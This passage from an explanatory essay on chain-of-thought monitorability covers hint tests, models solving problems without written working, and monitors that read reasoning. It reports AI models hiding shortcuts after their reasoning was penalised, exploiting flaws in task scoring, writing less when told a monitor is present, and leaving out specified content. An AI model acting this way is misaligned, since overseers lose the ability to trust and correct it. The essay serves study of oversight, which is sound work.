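The reader's estimate falls only from 50% to 43%, so the reader learns little from the text. The 50% is an assumption, but when the disclosure rate is low, the absence of a disclosure is weak evidence whatever the starting estimate.

More recent tests cover a wider range of influences. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests in which a separate model reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and predicts something about the first model's behaviour. The influence may be a hint about the answer, remembered information about the user that could affect a recommendation, or a suggestion that pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement. The recommendation test is the closest to the councillor's case. Researchers planted all of these influences, though, and a model may mention the ones it meets in ordinary use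 more or less often.

### Newer models write less down

A hint test only works if the model writes out some of its reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of processing for each word it produces, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them in later steps. A model that can do more without writing has less need to write out its steps, just as someone good at mental arithmetic has less need for paper.

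The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tracks how well people can monitor AI systems when it tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

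Those times estimate how hard the problems are, and they don't show how often Astra skips its working when it is free to write. But Astra does seem to write less in practice. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, but denies that this was intentional. It also mentions a press report that a new technique for improving the model's performance may have made its thinking less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage from OpenAI's safety documentation in which the company's own tests show a decrease in how much incriminating information Astra's reasoning contains when it misbehaves.

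Nobody has to want this for it to happen. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) looks at two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes when told to. The first improves with some changes to the model's design and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words))

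A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words each time. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers are therefore likely to make a model depend less on written steps just by improving it.

The evidence on the second warning sign, models' control over their written reasoning, changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability fell quickly with further training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found recent models better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this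 up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues, who carried out OpenAI's November study, conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins, with good reason. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, which compares 12 models, the link between controlling the reasoning and being hard to monitor depends on the kind of control and the test used. I find the evidence on reasoning without writing more convincing, because a model that can solve a problem without text could plausibly leave the text out.

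Being watched may also change what a model writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present, as 凤凰网 also reports. A search log is still complete in this case because the software records every search, even if the agent searches differently when it knows it is being watched.

### Penalising the written reasoning

Penalising a model for writing that it is about to take a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the way a task is scored, can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

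The reason is easiest to see if the penalty depends only on the text. With a penalty of size c for each shortcut the model mentions, the average cost is

expected penalty = c · P(shortcut) · P(mentions it | shortcut)

The model can reduce this by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and nothing in the penalty favours the first.

The figures suggest that the model may have done both. If 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the shortcuts taken, the model went from mentioning 88.8% of its shortcuts to mentioning 63.6%. For mentioned shortcuts to fall by 61%, the total must have fallen by about 46%:

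0.39 × 0.888 / 0.636 ≈ 0.54

If the percentages are shares of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty there would be about 54 afterwards, but the number of hidden ones would have risen from 11 to about 20. If they are shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts more than tripled. Either way, a developer who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well it worked.

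Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result came from an accident rather than a designed experiment, and similar accidents at other companies have had different results. OpenAI, for example, unintentionally graded the written reasoning of some models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still tries to avoid such grading because it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative.

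The two cases could differ because of how strong the pressure was or what it rewarded. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so the model had something specific to stop mentioning. General grading of the whole output might do less damage, or damage that is harder to find.

This result complicates process supervision, which relies on judging steps. A judge who can read only the model's own account rewards whatever account looks best. The risk is smaller when the judge scores something the software has recorded. A search agent that loses marks for citing a page it never opened can't avoid the penalty by describing the page differently; it has to open the page or drop the citation. Similarly, penalising a coding agent for altering a test file is safer than penalising it for writing that it will alter the file, provided the software records every change to the file.

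Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully protect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning can become less informative. One is that the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits learned for the answer can spread to the reasoning. The paper studies another, in which the task reward is faulty.

### Useful evidence, especially on hard tasks

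Reasoning text can be worth reading even when it is unfaithful. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, took this position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, as with every other known way of overseeing AI, and recommended using the text alongside other methods for as long as it remained useful.

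The case for monitoring a model's visible reasoning rests on comparing it with the alternatives. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. OpenAI, where they worked, writes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that the difference can be large. The researchers also found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

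This fits with the low disclosure rates in the hint tests. A monitor doesn't need a disclosure every time if it can follow up the ones it gets. In the daily news audit, for instance, Claude's reasoning often contained warnings that its answers lacked.

The text should also be more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. If a calculation is too long for the model to do without writing, the intermediate results have to appear somewhere, and changing them should change the answer. 凤凰网 reports that AISI similarly expects monitoring to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

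But that protection covers fewer tasks as models improve. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing anything doesn't need to write "1968 − 1921 = 47". Most of the reasoning between searches is about that simple, such as noticing that a page names the architect or that two dates conflict. So the model can usually do without the stated reasoning in a search trace, even if the whole task takes an hour.

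Even reasoning that a model must write out to reach its answer may leave out what a reader wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about process (which steps the model took) from questions about influence (why it gave the answer it did). A cost estimate for repairing the Halden Library might require pages of written arithmetic, all of which the model uses. But the model could have picked the highest plausible price for every item because the councillor said she wanted the building demolished, and it wouldn't need to write that reason down to complete the estimate.

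A person or monitor also has to notice any problem the text reveals, such as a shortcut. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, including that the monitor catches the harm. People who saw a chatbot's reasoning still often accepted its wrong answers.

Most of this evidence concerns developers and testers, who can read far more of the text than customers. The big companies mostly show customers no more than a summary, which can omit the one sentence that mentions a hint.

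Instead of reading a summary, the councillor would do better to ask the same question in several new conversations, sometimes saying that she wants the library protected, sometimes that she wants it demolished, and sometimes giving no preference. If the advice follows her stated wishes, she has found an influence that might not appear in the model's reasoning.
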